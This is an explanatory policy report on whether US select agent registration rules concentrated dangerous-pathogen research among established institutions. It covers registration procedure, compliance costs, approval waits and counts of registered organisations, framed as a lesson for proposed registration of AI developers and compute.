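# Did registration rules for dangerous pathogen research concentrate the field among incumbents, and what follows for registering AI developers and compute?

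## What are the pathogen rules, and what would count as concentration?

The United States government currently regulates 63 pathogens and toxins because they could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The law calls them select agents, and they include the organisms that cause anthrax, plague, smallpox and several diseases of livestock and crops, as well as the Ebola virus and the toxin ricin. An organisation that wants to hold one must first register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs jointly with the US Department of Agriculture.

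Complying with such rules takes money and staff time, which a large university can usually spare more easily than a small laboratory. Registration might therefore have pushed small laboratories out, discouraged newcomers and left the field to its incumbents, meaning the organisations and researchers already active when the rules took effect. Proposals to register the developers of the most capable AI models and the owners of large computing clusters now raise the same worry.

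### From mail-order plague to the 1997 transfer rule

In 1995, according to the National Select Agent Registry, people could transfer dangerous pathogens within the United States without meeting any licensing, registration or safety requirements. That May, Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbes. Harris was an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and was linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. Morse (2015) gives the fullest account in *Pathogen Security*. It is an insider's history, because Morse co-chaired the government committee that drafted the response.

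The supplier told Harris that only an established laboratory could open an account. He faxed false information on a forged letterhead, gave his home as the laboratory's address, and phoned in the order. The supplier shipped the vials four days later. In the meantime, Harris had called to complain about the wait. When he described his planned experiments, the staff became suspicious and alerted CDC. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. Because no law forbade him to acquire plague bacteria, the case ended with a guilty plea to one count of wire fraud.

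A review begun by the National Security Council then found that federal rules restricted dangerous plant and animal pathogens to qualified institutions, but that no similar rules covered pathogens that infect people. Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996. Section 511 directed the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer, while keeping them available for legitimate research and education.

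CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) put the law into practice from 15 April 1997. The first list had 42 agents and toxins. A facility had to register to send or receive one, and every shipment needed a form listing the two parties, the agent, the quantity and the proposed use.

The rule did not cover possession, so a laboratory with anthrax already in its freezer had no duties under it until it sent the culture elsewhere. CDC expected about 1,000 facilities to register. Under Congress's small-business test, it in effect dismissed concerns because the rule "would primarily affect large research institutions". CDC asserted this in an impact statement and did not present a count. Still, it suggests that large organisations already dominated the field before any registration duty began, so their dominance in later figures may not be a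 result of registration.

### The anthrax letters and the 2002 Act

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went through the US mail, causing 22 cases of the disease and five deaths. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which many laboratories used for research and vaccine trials. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held anthrax, particularly the Ames strain. CDC could name only those that had registered because they had shipped or received anthrax since April 1997, and Morse thinks the list was probably incomplete.

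The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes how the FBI built its own list. Investigators went through CDC's records of every anthrax transfer between 1997 and 2001, subpoenaed anthrax inventories from more than 100 high-containment laboratories, interviewed scientists at each, and searched the scientific literature for mentions of the strain. In February 2002 they subpoenaed samples from 16 US laboratories, one of which turned out not to have the strain. Eighteen American facilities and two foreign ones eventually supplied samples.

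Congress also saw the gap. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 6 November 2001, Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that "nobody knows how many labs actually have them" (transcript published as *Germs, Toxins and Terror*, 2002).

Congress had by then already changed the criminal law. Before the attacks, as the FBI's James Caruso told the Senate Judiciary Committee, prosecutors had to prove that a person held an agent for an illegal purpose. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that research, protection or another peaceful purpose did not reasonably justify. The Act also barred "restricted persons" from select agents altogether. The categories were:

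- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime carrying more than a year in prison;
- fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- people in the country illegally;
- nationals of states that the US government designates as supporters of terrorism, unless they are lawful permanent residents;
- anyone ever committed to a mental institution or, in the statute's language, adjudicated "a mental defective";
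- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed services.

The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 (the Bioterrorism Act) made the larger change by extending registration from transfer to possession and use. It also required federal screening of people with access, created a national database of holders, gave the Department of Agriculture a parallel list for animal and plant diseases, and ordered a review of the lists at least every two years. *Homeland Security* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said programme staff estimated that the law could expand their responsibilities tenfold, because many more facilities held select agents than had registered to transfer them.

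The detailed rules followed in stages. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), an interim rule issued that December, took effect on 7 February 2003, with its remaining duties phased in up to 12 November. A second interim rule in November 2003 let CDC issue provisional certificates and grant provisional access before security checks were finished. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) made the scheme permanent from 18 April 2005. The strict regime therefore has no single start date, and anyone comparing research before and after it must choose a cutoff between June 2002 and the end of 2003.

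### Tier 1

The 2005 rule applied the same controls to every listed agent, even though some could do far more harm than others. Researchers objected that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. In 2009 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. President Obama adopted the second idea in Executive Order 13546 of July 2010, which directed the two departments to single out the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage.

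A federal panel chose 13 of them, now called Tier 1 agents. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) amended the regulations, though some provisions took effect only in April 2013. Holders of Tier 1 agents must put three physical barriers between the agent and an intruder, install intrusion detection, and assess the suitability of staff before and during their access. The staff assessments owe much to the Justice Department's conclusion that the 2001 spores came from a federal laboratory. Morse explains that this finding turned attention towards the insider threat.

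### Notice, approval and funding conditions

"Registration" can mean several quite different legal duties, and they should affect a field in different ways.

The lightest kind of rule is notice, where an organisation tells the government what it holds or does and carries on. The select agent programme used notice once, briefly, in the summer of 2002, when every facility with a listed human pathogen had to declare it by 10 September. CDC and the Department of Agriculture planned to post the form to about 190,000 facilities. Giving notice takes little more time than filling in a form and is unlikely to drive anyone out by itself, though some holders may prefer to destroy an old culture rather than declare it.

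Select agent "registration" has been a licence from the start, because it requires approval before work begins. Under the 1997 rule, CDC could refuse or withdraw the registration of a facility that could not handle an agent safely. CDC studied several models when drafting the rule, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing of radioactive materials. Since 2003, organisations have needed a certificate to possess, use or transfer a select agent, and the certificate covers only the agents, activities and locations it names. Two kinds of experiment also need specific approval: deliberately transferring drug resistance to an agent that does not acquire it naturally, where this could compromise treatment, and creating recombinant DNA that contains genes for certain highly lethal toxins.

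The 2012 rule combined notice and approval. Holders of three newly listed viruses, including the SARS virus, had until 4 December 2012 to notify CDC. Those not yet registered had until 3 April 2013 to meet every requirement.

Much of what an applicant must show concerns biosafety levels, the four grades of laboratory containment. Each level has stricter requirements for buildings, equipment and working practices than the one below it. Level 1 is for microbes that are very unlikely to cause human disease, and level 2 is for those that can cause disease but seldom spread in the community. Level 3 is for those that cause severe diseases such as anthrax, and level 4 is for those that cause severe diseases such as Ebola, for which there is usually no effective treatment or vaccine.

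A government can also leave an activity legal but attach conditions to its funding. When CDC wrote its 2002 rule, new grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, already required select agent researchers to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA. CDC argued from this that most laboratories either complied or were preparing to. Funding conditions are also the main form of US oversight for dual-use research of concern, life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. These conditions don't cover privately funded laboratories, but in a field that depends on federal grants they may restrict laboratories almost as much as a licence would.

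Approval is the most likely of these instruments to concentrate the field. Many of its costs, such as those of a security plan, an alarm system or a designated responsible official, are about the same for a laboratory that publishes one paper a year as for one that publishes thirty. Newcomers must also wait for approval before they can start, and the government can refuse them.

### Measuring concentration

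Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations account for most of a field's activity. The simplest indicator is the number of organisations. Entry and exit rates measure turnover. The entry rate is the number of organisations that join the field in a period divided by the number at the start of the period, and the exit rate is the number that leave divided by the same starting number. A third measure is the combined share of activity held by the largest few organisations, often the largest four.

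Economists also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which takes every organisation into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

Here s₁ is the first organisation's share of the field's output, written as a fraction, and N is the number of organisations. The index equals 1 when one organisation produces all the output and 1/N when all N produce equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large ones far more weight than small ones.

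A hypothetical field shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose five laboratories each produce 19% of the papers and five others produce 1% each. The index is 5 × 0.19² + 5 × 0.01² = 0.181. If the five small laboratories close and the remaining five produce 20% each, the index becomes 5 × 0.20² = 0.200. It rises only from 0.181 to 0.200, although half the laboratories have closed. The table shows two other changes from the same starting point.

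| Invented case | Laboratories | Share of four largest | Index | Output from newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 76% | 0.181 | none |
| Five small laboratories close | 5 | 80% | 0.200 | none |
| One large laboratory grows to 55%, the other four large ones shrink to 10% each | 10 | 85% | 0.343 | none |
| Five newcomers replace the five large laboratories at the same size | 10 | 76% | 0.181 | 95% |

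In the third row, the index nearly doubles although no laboratory has opened or closed. In the fourth, the count and the index stay the same while the incumbents lose almost the whole field. Showing that rules favoured incumbents therefore requires evidence of who entered, who left and how large the survivors became.

Real registers are also hard to interpret because the number of registrations may not match the number of organisations or laboratories. Under the 2002 rule, a certificate covers one physical location, meaning a building or complex at a single mailing address, so a university with several campuses may need more than one. A single registered entity, the organisation that holds the registration, may also contain many laboratories. One commenter complained to CDC that the word "entity" made little sense for a university whose laboratories were hundreds of miles apart.

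The list also changes. Federal officials added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005 and have removed other agents since, and an organisation whose only agent comes off the list can leave the register without stopping any research. Some of these decisions are close calls. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, 2022) scored pathogens on 15 criteria of public health and bioterrorism risk and found that some would be near the cut-off wherever it was drawn.

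The worst gap in the data is the period before 2002, when nobody recorded who possessed these pathogens. The lack of records hampered the FBI, and researchers also have no baseline to compare with later counts of registered entities.

For these reasons the evidence has to cover three outcomes separately. The first is the number of laboratories, which the register of entities only approximates. The second is the entry of researchers, including whether new people took up work on select agents, whether they stayed, and whom the security checks or paperwork kept away. The third is output, which covers the number of papers, their spread across institutions and the cost per paper. Papers from well before 2002 list dates, authors and addresses, so they can supply some of the baseline that the register lacks.

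## What must a laboratory do to register, and what does it cost?

A laboratory must have its building, staff and plans ready for inspection before it may hold any amount of a select agent. The Federal Select Agent Program describes the procedure in its *2024 Annual Report*, published in September 2025.

### From application to certificate

On the application form, a laboratory describes its facility, the agents it wants to hold, the people who will have access to them, and the work it will do and where. It sends the form to CDC if the agents threaten only people, and to the Department of Agriculture if they threaten only animals or plants. If its agents fall under both agencies, it may apply to either.

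The organisation must also appoint a responsible official, defined in CDC's 2005 rule as someone with the authority and control to make sure the organisation complies. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* (Jonsson, Cole and colleagues, 2013) describes the job, drawing on the experience of a network of university containment laboratories. The official or a deputy checks the physical stock of agents every quarter, and the official reports any loss to CDC and investigates it.

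Anyone who needs access to an agent must first pass an FBI records check, called a security risk assessment. The responsible official asks the programme to add the person to the registration and obtains an identifying number. The person then completes a questionnaire and supplies two sets of fingerprints. The FBI looks for anything that would make the applicant a "restricted person" under the USA PATRIOT Act, and the programme uses the result to refuse access or approve it for three years.

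Some employers add their own checks. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes these checks for work at biosafety level 4. Medical and behavioural health screening generally takes one or two months, sometimes longer. A federal background investigation takes three to 24 months, depending on the clearance and the person's history. Other institutions require only the FBI check, so not every registered laboratory faces these long waits.

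The applicant must write plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and test them every year. The security plan has to start from an assessment of the site's risks. The inventory rules are more tedious. Jonsson and colleagues explain that for every stock in long-term storage, the laboratory records where it came from, which building, room, freezer, shelf and box it is in, who took it out and why, and who put it back. Paper logs are acceptable, but the network recommends barcode software that each laboratory can adapt. One organisation told CDC that it would struggle to keep such records current until it had installed badge or barcode readers in every laboratory and storage area. It asked for flexibility in the meantime, and CDC refused.

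Programme staff review the application and then inspect the site. An applicant that meets every requirement receives a certificate and may then acquire the agents. Each shipment needs a separate approval, which the 2005 rule made valid for only 30 days. One commenter had asked CDC to answer shipping requests promptly, such as within one or two business days. CDC declined to set a deadline because it must first check that both parties are in good standing.

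Organisations must typically renew their registration at least every three years, usually after a comprehensive inspection. Between renewals, they must request an amendment whenever certain details change. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments that needed review in 2024, or about four for each registered entity. Of these, 794 concerned the research. Organisations changed an approved work objective 551 times, added one 126 times and removed one 117 times. Another 47 amendments covered changes to rooms, and 46 covered changes of responsible official. Most of this paperwork therefore arises because scientists change what they are working on, which active laboratories do often.

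If an inspection finds serious failings, the organisation can agree a corrective plan with the programme. Otherwise it has 30 days to fix them before it risks suspension. Inconsistent inspections were among the problems a federal committee took up in 2015 (Haines and Gronvall, 2023, *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*). Inconsistency is probably hardest on applicants who have never been through an inspection and can't tell what the next inspector will want. Expulsion is rare, though, and in 2024 the programme didn't suspend or revoke any registrations.

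### What Tier 1 agents add

About half of registered entities hold at least one Tier 1 agent, so they need the three physical barriers, intrusion detection system and staff assessments that CDC introduced in its 2012 rule. Jonsson and colleagues describe a typical arrangement with four barriers, one more than the minimum: a perimeter with controlled entry points around the building, electronic locks on the building, more electronic locks on the laboratory, and locks on the freezers.

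Morse lists the other Tier 1 duties, which mostly concern people and procedures. The organisation must work out how long its security force would take to respond to an alarm. It must keep the laboratory secure if a power cut disables the locks, screen visitors, their belongings and their vehicles, and restrict access outside working hours. Staff attend an annual briefing on insider threats and join an occupational health programme. Haines and Gronvall explain that the suitability assessments rely on observation, people reporting their own problems and colleagues reporting each other.

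A laboratory with one Tier 1 agent needs the same barriers and alarm as a laboratory with ten.

### Waiting for approval

In 2024 the programme had 15 applications for new registrations under review, only three of which had arrived that year. The table shows when applicants filed them and the outcome of each.

| Year filed | Under review during 2024 | Approved in 2024 | Withdrawn | Still under review at year's end |
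|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

One successful applicant had waited at least four years, and two that applied in 2022 had waited at least two years without an answer. Another got its certificate the year it applied.

These figures show that some applicants wait for years, but they exaggerate the typical wait. An application filed in 2022 and approved in 2023 would not appear in the table, while a slow one is counted year after year. A fair average would require the filing and approval dates of everyone who applied in a given year, including those who gave up.

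The annual report doesn't give the cause of the delays. An applicant may have filed before its laboratory was finished, or taken a long time to correct what inspectors found. The programme may have been slow, and the pandemic may have held up both sides. Slow writing of inspection reports is unlikely to explain waits of several years. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2025 Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary*, published in June 2026, final inspection reports took an average of 19 business days. The programme met its 30-day target for 88% of the 164 reports it issued in 2025. Nearly all the late ones followed the lapse in federal funding that autumn, and every report was on time in the three previous years.

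A long wait for approval does most harm to a young laboratory. A research grant commonly lasts three to five years, and a new group leader needs publications to win the next one. If approval takes two years, the laboratory must pay for a secure room and trained staff while it is still forbidden to hold the organism. A researcher who joins a registered organisation skips initial registration and can work under an amendment to the existing certificate. In 2024 the programme approved 126 new work objectives at registered organisations and received three applications from new organisations. Many of the 126 probably came from established scientists, but the difference suggests that researchers entering the field more often join a registered organisation than register a new one.

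### What compliance costs

The fullest public argument about cost was between universities and CDC, in comments on the interim rule and CDC's replies in the 2005 rule. CDC had estimated an annualised cost of $153,000, which spreads the initial spending over several years. About eight of the dozen commenters on the economic analysis thought CDC's estimates were far too low. Their figures ranged from $1 million to $4 million in the first year, and from nearly $100,000 to $700,000 a year after that. One university expected to spend $300,000 on card readers, alarms and cameras alone. Another expected to spend $400,000 on the same items for a single biosafety level 3 laboratory, not counting its other select agent laboratories.

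CDC replied that the highest estimate, $4 million in the first year and $700,000 a year afterwards, came from a state university system with ten schools, and was close to CDC's own figures when divided among five or six of them. Another university expected to spend more than $1 million to start up. CDC said this was about 40% above its estimate for a model facility, which implies that CDC expected a start-up cost of roughly $700,000. It dismissed the higher figure because the university had given too little detail to check.

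The universities had a reason to give high estimates, since several were asking for federal money to cover the cost of complying with the rule. But even by CDC's numbers, the expense is serious for a small laboratory.

CDC cut its estimate of the national cost from $41 million a year in 2002 to $16 million in 2005, because fewer organisations registered, fewer people needed FBI checks and fewer shipments took place than it had expected. CDC considered whether the total was lower because the rule had driven people away, and rejected that explanation. It said that it had deliberately contacted far more facilities than necessary, and that many of those that didn't register turned out to be unaffected, such as users of Botox.

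CDC acknowledged that about 200 entities had destroyed or transferred their agents rather than register, but it believed most had done so for reasons that did not threaten research. It gave three typical cases: some researchers had already finished their grant-funded work, some universities had moved their select agent work to fewer locations, and some hospitals had used the agents only for quality checks and could easily substitute others. CDC based this on its experience of handling the registrations and gave no breakdown of the 200. The universities' moves are also a small example of concentration, even though the universities lost no research.

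Neither CDC estimate included the value of lost research. One commenter argued that the annual cost would far exceed $100 million if that value were counted. CDC answered that few universities would abandon lines of research and that any attempt to measure the loss would be highly speculative.

In 2004 and 2005 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, surveyed select agent researchers. Morse reports that about 40% said they had used research money for the required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations at home or abroad. The 40% figure doesn't show how much they spent, and the survey came soon after the 2003 rules, when laboratories were still buying equipment. Still, it indicates that universities did not absorb the whole cost. Commenters on the rule had warned that universities might be unable to reclaim the full amount because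 of caps on what they may recover from federal grants.

A 2006 study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that researchers complained mainly about:

- the time and money that security upgrades and procedures took;
- bureaucracy;
- the tedium of counting samples;
- barriers to international collaboration.

In a later survey by Sutton, also reported by Morse, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated, although many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Such surveys reach people still in the field, so they probably understate the burden on those who left or never started.

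Shurtleff and colleagues show that much of the burden of working at biosafety level 4 is the time it takes. Researchers wear inflated suits connected to air hoses. Entering the laboratory takes at least 15 minutes and leaving takes about 20, and changing gloves and testing the suit for leaks can add another 15 to 30. New workers must log many hours under a mentor before they may go in alone. To take samples out, a laboratory needs a proven way of killing the virus in them, and testing a new method can take a month. Most of these burdens would exist without any register, because the viruses are so deadly. Only eight registered entities had such laboratories in 2024, so their experience is a poor guide to that of other registered entities.

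Level 3 laboratories are far more typical, since 77% of registered entities are approved to work in one. Jonsson and colleagues write that registration, permits, training and compliance at these laboratories require "substantial investment of administrative resources", and that training and record-keeping necessarily slow research down. They give no dollar figures. The cost per published paper, which a later section examines, includes much besides compliance.

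### Why fixed costs favour large organisations

Some compliance costs, such as that of a security plan, are fixed however much research an organisation does, and others rise with the amount of work. If F is the fixed cost per year, v the extra cost of each project and n the number of projects, then the compliance cost per project is:

F/n + v

The first term shrinks as n grows, so a large organisation pays less per project even though it pays more in total.

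In an invented example, a laboratory with an annual budget of $500,000 and a centre with $10 million each pay $200,000 a year in fixed compliance costs. That is 40% of the laboratory's budget and 2% of the centre's. Each project costs another $10,000 in checks and training, and the laboratory runs two projects a year while the centre runs 40. Compliance then costs the laboratory $110,000 per project and the centre $15,000. In total, it takes 44% of the laboratory's budget and 6% of the centre's.

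With shares like these, a small laboratory may leave the field, and a newcomer of the same size may never enter. One commenter warned CDC that smaller entities might give up select agents because the requirements were too costly and difficult. Several others expected fewer institutions and locations to do the research. CDC answered that if an institution did stop, other universities would probably take up its work, especially where grants paid for it. CDC may well be right, but the field would then become more concentrated, because the remaining institutions would gain the work that others gave up.

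The size of the effect depends on how much of the cost is fixed. A university needs one responsible official whether it has one select agent laboratory or six, though six will take more of that person's time. The costs of FBI checks, health monitoring and hands-on training rise with the number of staff. Locks and cameras fall in between, because each new laboratory needs its own. The university that expected to spend $400,000 on a single laboratory would have had to spend more on the others. CDC treated the cost to the ten-school system as the sum of the costs at several schools. Both cases suggest that large organisations save less than in the invented example, particularly when their laboratories are spread over several sites.

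### Shared laboratories, compliance offices and exemptions

Researchers can avoid some of the fixed cost by sharing a building. After the anthrax letters, an expert panel convened by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, concluded that academic research on these pathogens needed specialised facilities. The federal government then awarded grants to build 13 regional and two national biocontainment laboratories. Jonsson and colleagues name Duke, Tulane, the University of Pittsburgh and the University of Louisville among the hosts. Scientists who use one of these buildings can share its locks, emergency power, training courses and safety staff.

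The grants paid for construction, but the hosts still need continuing support to run the buildings. Sharing also creates queues. Shurtleff and colleagues report that at level 4, drug and vaccine studies done to regulators' standards take priority and compete with basic research for space, equipment and staff. A newcomer without a building may gain access to a shared one and still have to wait for space.

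A university's central safety department spreads costs in a similar way, because the same staff can write plans, train people and prepare for inspections on behalf of every select agent laboratory. Online courses reduce the cost further, although new staff still need hands-on instruction in small groups. A small laboratory at a university with such a department may therefore cope better than a larger one that has to do everything itself. If so, the rules favour large institutions over small ones, but not necessarily large research groups over small ones within the same institution.

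Exemptions spare some organisations from registering for a minor or accidental holding. Toxins count only above certain cumulative amounts. The commenter who objected to the word "entity" did so partly because a single total would cover a whole university. A small organisation can more easily stay under such a limit.

Clinical and diagnostic laboratories do not have to register merely because a patient's sample turns out to contain a select agent. They must report the finding and then transfer the sample to a registered entity, destroy it, or register to keep it. CDC received 1,391 such reports in 2024, 23% of them from unregistered laboratories. The exemption spares ordinary hospitals from needing certificates for organisms they never meant to handle, but it leaves many of the people at risk outside the registration system. Unregistered laboratories accounted for 190 of the 273 accidental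 releases reported that year, and they gave medical monitoring or treatment to 876 people, none of whom fell ill.

Researchers can also ask the programme to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent form of a toxin from the rules. It posts approved exclusions on its website so that others, including laboratories without a certificate, can use the same strain for some related work. The programme received one new request in 2024, for a weakened African swine fever virus, and denied it.

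## Did the number of registered laboratories fall?

The number of registered organisations fell by 21% in nine years, from 291 at the end of 2015 to 230 at the end of 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program reports the number of registered organisations but not how many laboratories they run, so it is harder to say whether the number of laboratories also fell.

### The counts since 1997

Figures from before 2012 are a poor guide to the trend. CDC expected about 1,000 facilities to register under the 1997 rule, but a count from those years would leave out those that stored agents without shipping or receiving them. No later figure for withdrawals includes the roughly 200 organisations that gave up their agents rather than register under the strict rules, although they may be the largest group that the rules removed from the field.

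| End of year | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | over 400 | registered facilities, according to Morse |
| 2015 | 291 | registered entities |
| 2019 | 247 | registered entities |
| 2021 | 233 | registered entities |
| 2022 | 234 | registered entities |
| 2023 | 226 | registered entities |
| 2024 | 230 | registered entities |

The 2021 and 2022 figures follow from the yearly changes that the programme published. The latest annual count is the one for 2024.

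The decline has slowed. The number of registered entities fell by 44 between 2015 and 2019, or 11 a year, and by 17 in the next five years. Nearly all of the loss since 2015 was among entities that deal mainly with CDC, whose number fell from 251 to 193. The number that deal mainly with the Department of Agriculture fell only from 40 to 37. A few entities may have switched between the two, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

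### The drop between 2012 and 2015

The number of registered organisations fell fastest before the annual reports began. If Morse's figure and the programme's measure the same thing, the register lost more than 110 organisations in three years, over three times the rate of the following four years.

The timing suggests that the 2012 rule caused the drop. Its Tier 1 security requirements took full effect in April 2013, and some laboratories may have decided that barriers, alarms and staff assessments cost more than the work was worth. But the rule also removed several agents from the list, including the fungi that cause valley fever and the Shiga toxins made by some gut bacteria. A laboratory that held no other listed agents could leave the register and continue the same work. The rule added three viruses too, which would have raised the count slightly.

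Part of the fall may also reflect a difference in what was counted. Morse referred to facilities, while the programme counts entities, so the two figures aren't comparable if some of those facilities shared a registration. No published breakdown shows how much each explanation contributed, so the drop remains unexplained. The gap matters because this was the only period in which a large new compliance cost coincided with a large fall in registrations.

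### More laboratories per organisation

The number of laboratories rose quickly while the register of organisations stabilised. The GAO reported in 2009 that the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the programme had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. In 2007 it had told Congress that the country had 15 level 4 laboratories, including at least one still being planned, compared with five before the 2001 attacks. Biodefence spending paid for much of this construction.

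The number of laboratories therefore more than tripled in the first years of the strict regime, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules simply shrank the field. The number of registered entities is also a poor guide to the number of laboratories. Somewhat over 400 entities were registered in 2012, and a typical one probably had about three level 3 laboratories, so a university could close one laboratory and open two more without changing the entity count.

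More recent figures show only how many entities were approved to work at each level. In 2024, 181 were approved for level 3 and eight for level 4, compared with 182 and eight in 2023.

The register also omits high-containment laboratories that hold no select agents, since they are not required to register. In 2007 the GAO found that no federal agency knew the total number of high-containment laboratories.

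### How many joined and how many left

The programme publishes a running total of withdrawals, which makes it possible to estimate how many organisations joined. Any change in the register must equal the new registrations minus the withdrawals and revocations. Rearranged, this gives:

new registrations = change in the register + withdrawals + revocations

The number of registered laboratories fell by 61 between the end of 2015 and the end of 2024. The programme counted 105 withdrawals from the start of 2015 to the end of 2024, and it revoked one registration in 2023. If all the withdrawals came after the 2015 count, there must have been 45 new registrations to leave a net fall of 61.

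The programme's count of 291 already excluded organisations that withdrew during 2015, so each of those withdrawals lowers the estimate by one. Any revocation between 2016 and 2022 would raise it by one, though revocations are rare. The last two years need no estimate, because the Federal Select Agent Program's 2023 report and the one after it give every figure in the calculation.

| Period | At start | New registrations | Withdrawals | Revocations | At end |
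|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | 291 | at most 38, plus any revocations | at most 95 | not known | 234 |
| 2023 | 234 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 226 |
| 2024 | 226 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 230 |

Withdrawals averaged almost 12 a year from 2015 to 2022. If 2015 was an average year and the programme revoked no registrations before 2023, then about 33 organisations joined between 2016 and 2024 and 94 left. These figures give nine-year entry and exit rates of 11% and 32% of the 291 organisations registered at the start. Some of the 33 may have been registered before, because an organisation that withdraws must apply again to rejoin.

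On these figures, the decline slowed because fewer organisations left. New registrations averaged just under four a year up to 2022 and 3.5 a year in 2023 and 2024, while withdrawals fell from 12 a year to seven and then three. The small increase in 2024 does not look like the start of a recovery, because six of the seven organisations approved that year had applied in earlier years, and new applications dropped from six in 2023 to three in 2024.

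Some applicants also withdraw before they reach the register. The programme had 18 applications under review at some point in those two years. It approved seven, applicants withdrew five, and six were still waiting at the end of 2024. Applicants therefore withdrew about two in five of the applications that reached an outcome. The reports do not explain the withdrawals. Some applicants may have lost a grant or a contract, and others may have tired of waiting for approval.

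Most of the recent turnover was among companies. Of the 11 organisations that left in 2023 and 2024, counting the revocation, seven were companies, two were universities and one was a state or local government laboratory. Companies make up only about a sixth of the register. The number of registered companies still rose in 2024, from 36 or 37 to 39, so four or five of that year's seven new entrants were probably companies. Ordinary business turnover would produce this pattern, because companies change products and contracts more often than state health departments give up duties such as testing for plague. Two years of data are too few to rule out compliance costs as another reason.

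### Why organisations withdraw

Officially, every organisation that withdrew in 2023 and 2024 did so because it no longer needed select agents. That reason could cover almost any cause, including the end of a company's vaccine contract or a university's decision that the work was too expensive to continue.

The rules give organisations a reason to leave once their work pauses. In a rule it proposed in January 2024, CDC spelled out that a registered organisation must meet every requirement for the agents on its certificate, whether or not it has any. A laboratory between projects therefore keeps paying for the same security and training. To withdraw, it must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered entity, and to return it must repeat the whole application. Fixed costs thus affect the number of registrations even when they are too low to stop active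 research, because keeping an unused registration is expensive. Organisations with a steady flow of projects seldom have to choose between paying for an unused registration and giving it up.

Projects end often. In 2023 and 2024 the programme approved 185 amendments removing a work objective from a registration and 187 adding one. The near balance suggests that the amount of approved work at registered organisations held steady, but an organisation with only one or two projects could end up with none.

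Mergers and moves also reduce the count. Two companies that combine may need only one registration, and a university that moves its select agent work onto one campus can give up the certificate for another campus. CDC described such moves when the strict rules began. These are the cases in which fewer registrations would mean more concentration with no loss of research, but the reports don't show how many of the 105 withdrawals were of this kind.

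Changes to the list may also have affected the count. A 2017 rule raised the amounts of several toxins that a person may hold without registering, which would have let some small holders leave. CDC later said it had mistakenly left out conotoxins, which come from cone snail venom, and proposed raising their limit from 100 to 200 milligrams. Additions to the list can raise the count without any new research. CDC considered adding four hantaviruses, which rodents carry and which can kill people, but decided against it. If it had added them, laboratories already working on them would have had to register.

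On 16 January 2025 the two departments removed five agents from the list. This was the most important recent change, but it came too late to affect the series. The parallel Agriculture Department rule in the Federal Register (2024) lists the five as African horse sickness virus, a mould that attacks maize and sugar cane, and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and wildlife and cause a flu-like illness in people. The three *Brucella* species were the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024, ahead of anthrax and plague.

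All three *Brucella* species were on the list throughout the period, so their removal cannot explain the fall from 291 to 230. It should lower the next count, because an organisation that held only *Brucella* can end its registration, while one with other select agents only has to amend it. A sharp fall in 2025 would then reflect deregulation rather than small laboratories giving up. The prospect of removal may also have had a small effect before 2025. CDC asked for views on it in March 2020, which gave laboratories interested only in *Brucella* some reason to put off registering.

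Some of the more direct complaints about entry into the field also came from the comments on *Brucella*. Of 335 responses in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the species from the list, and all 37 comments on the subject in 2024 favoured removing all three. Commenters told CDC that the restrictions had impaired work on diagnostic tests and vaccine delivery, and they linked the rules to fewer people entering *Brucella* research. The evidence for that link is testimony from commenters, many of them livestock associations and others who wanted the bacteria off the list, and CDC repeated no figures from them.

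CDC justified the change on medical grounds. Untreated infection usually kills only 1% to 2% of patients, antibiotics work, and people rarely infect each other. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which runs the Agriculture Department's part of the programme, was more direct about the burden: "Removing regulatory barriers will greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics" (APHIS 2024). Regulators rarely admit so plainly that their own rules held back research, though the statement is a forecast and applies to agents they had decided were not dangerous enough to list.

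### Is the register more concentrated?

A fall in the number of organisations increases concentration only in the narrowest sense. If all organisations had equal shares of the field, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 0.0034 with 291 organisations and 0.0043 with 230, both very low. The index would be many times higher if a handful of centres dominated the field, but the number of organisations does not show whether they do.

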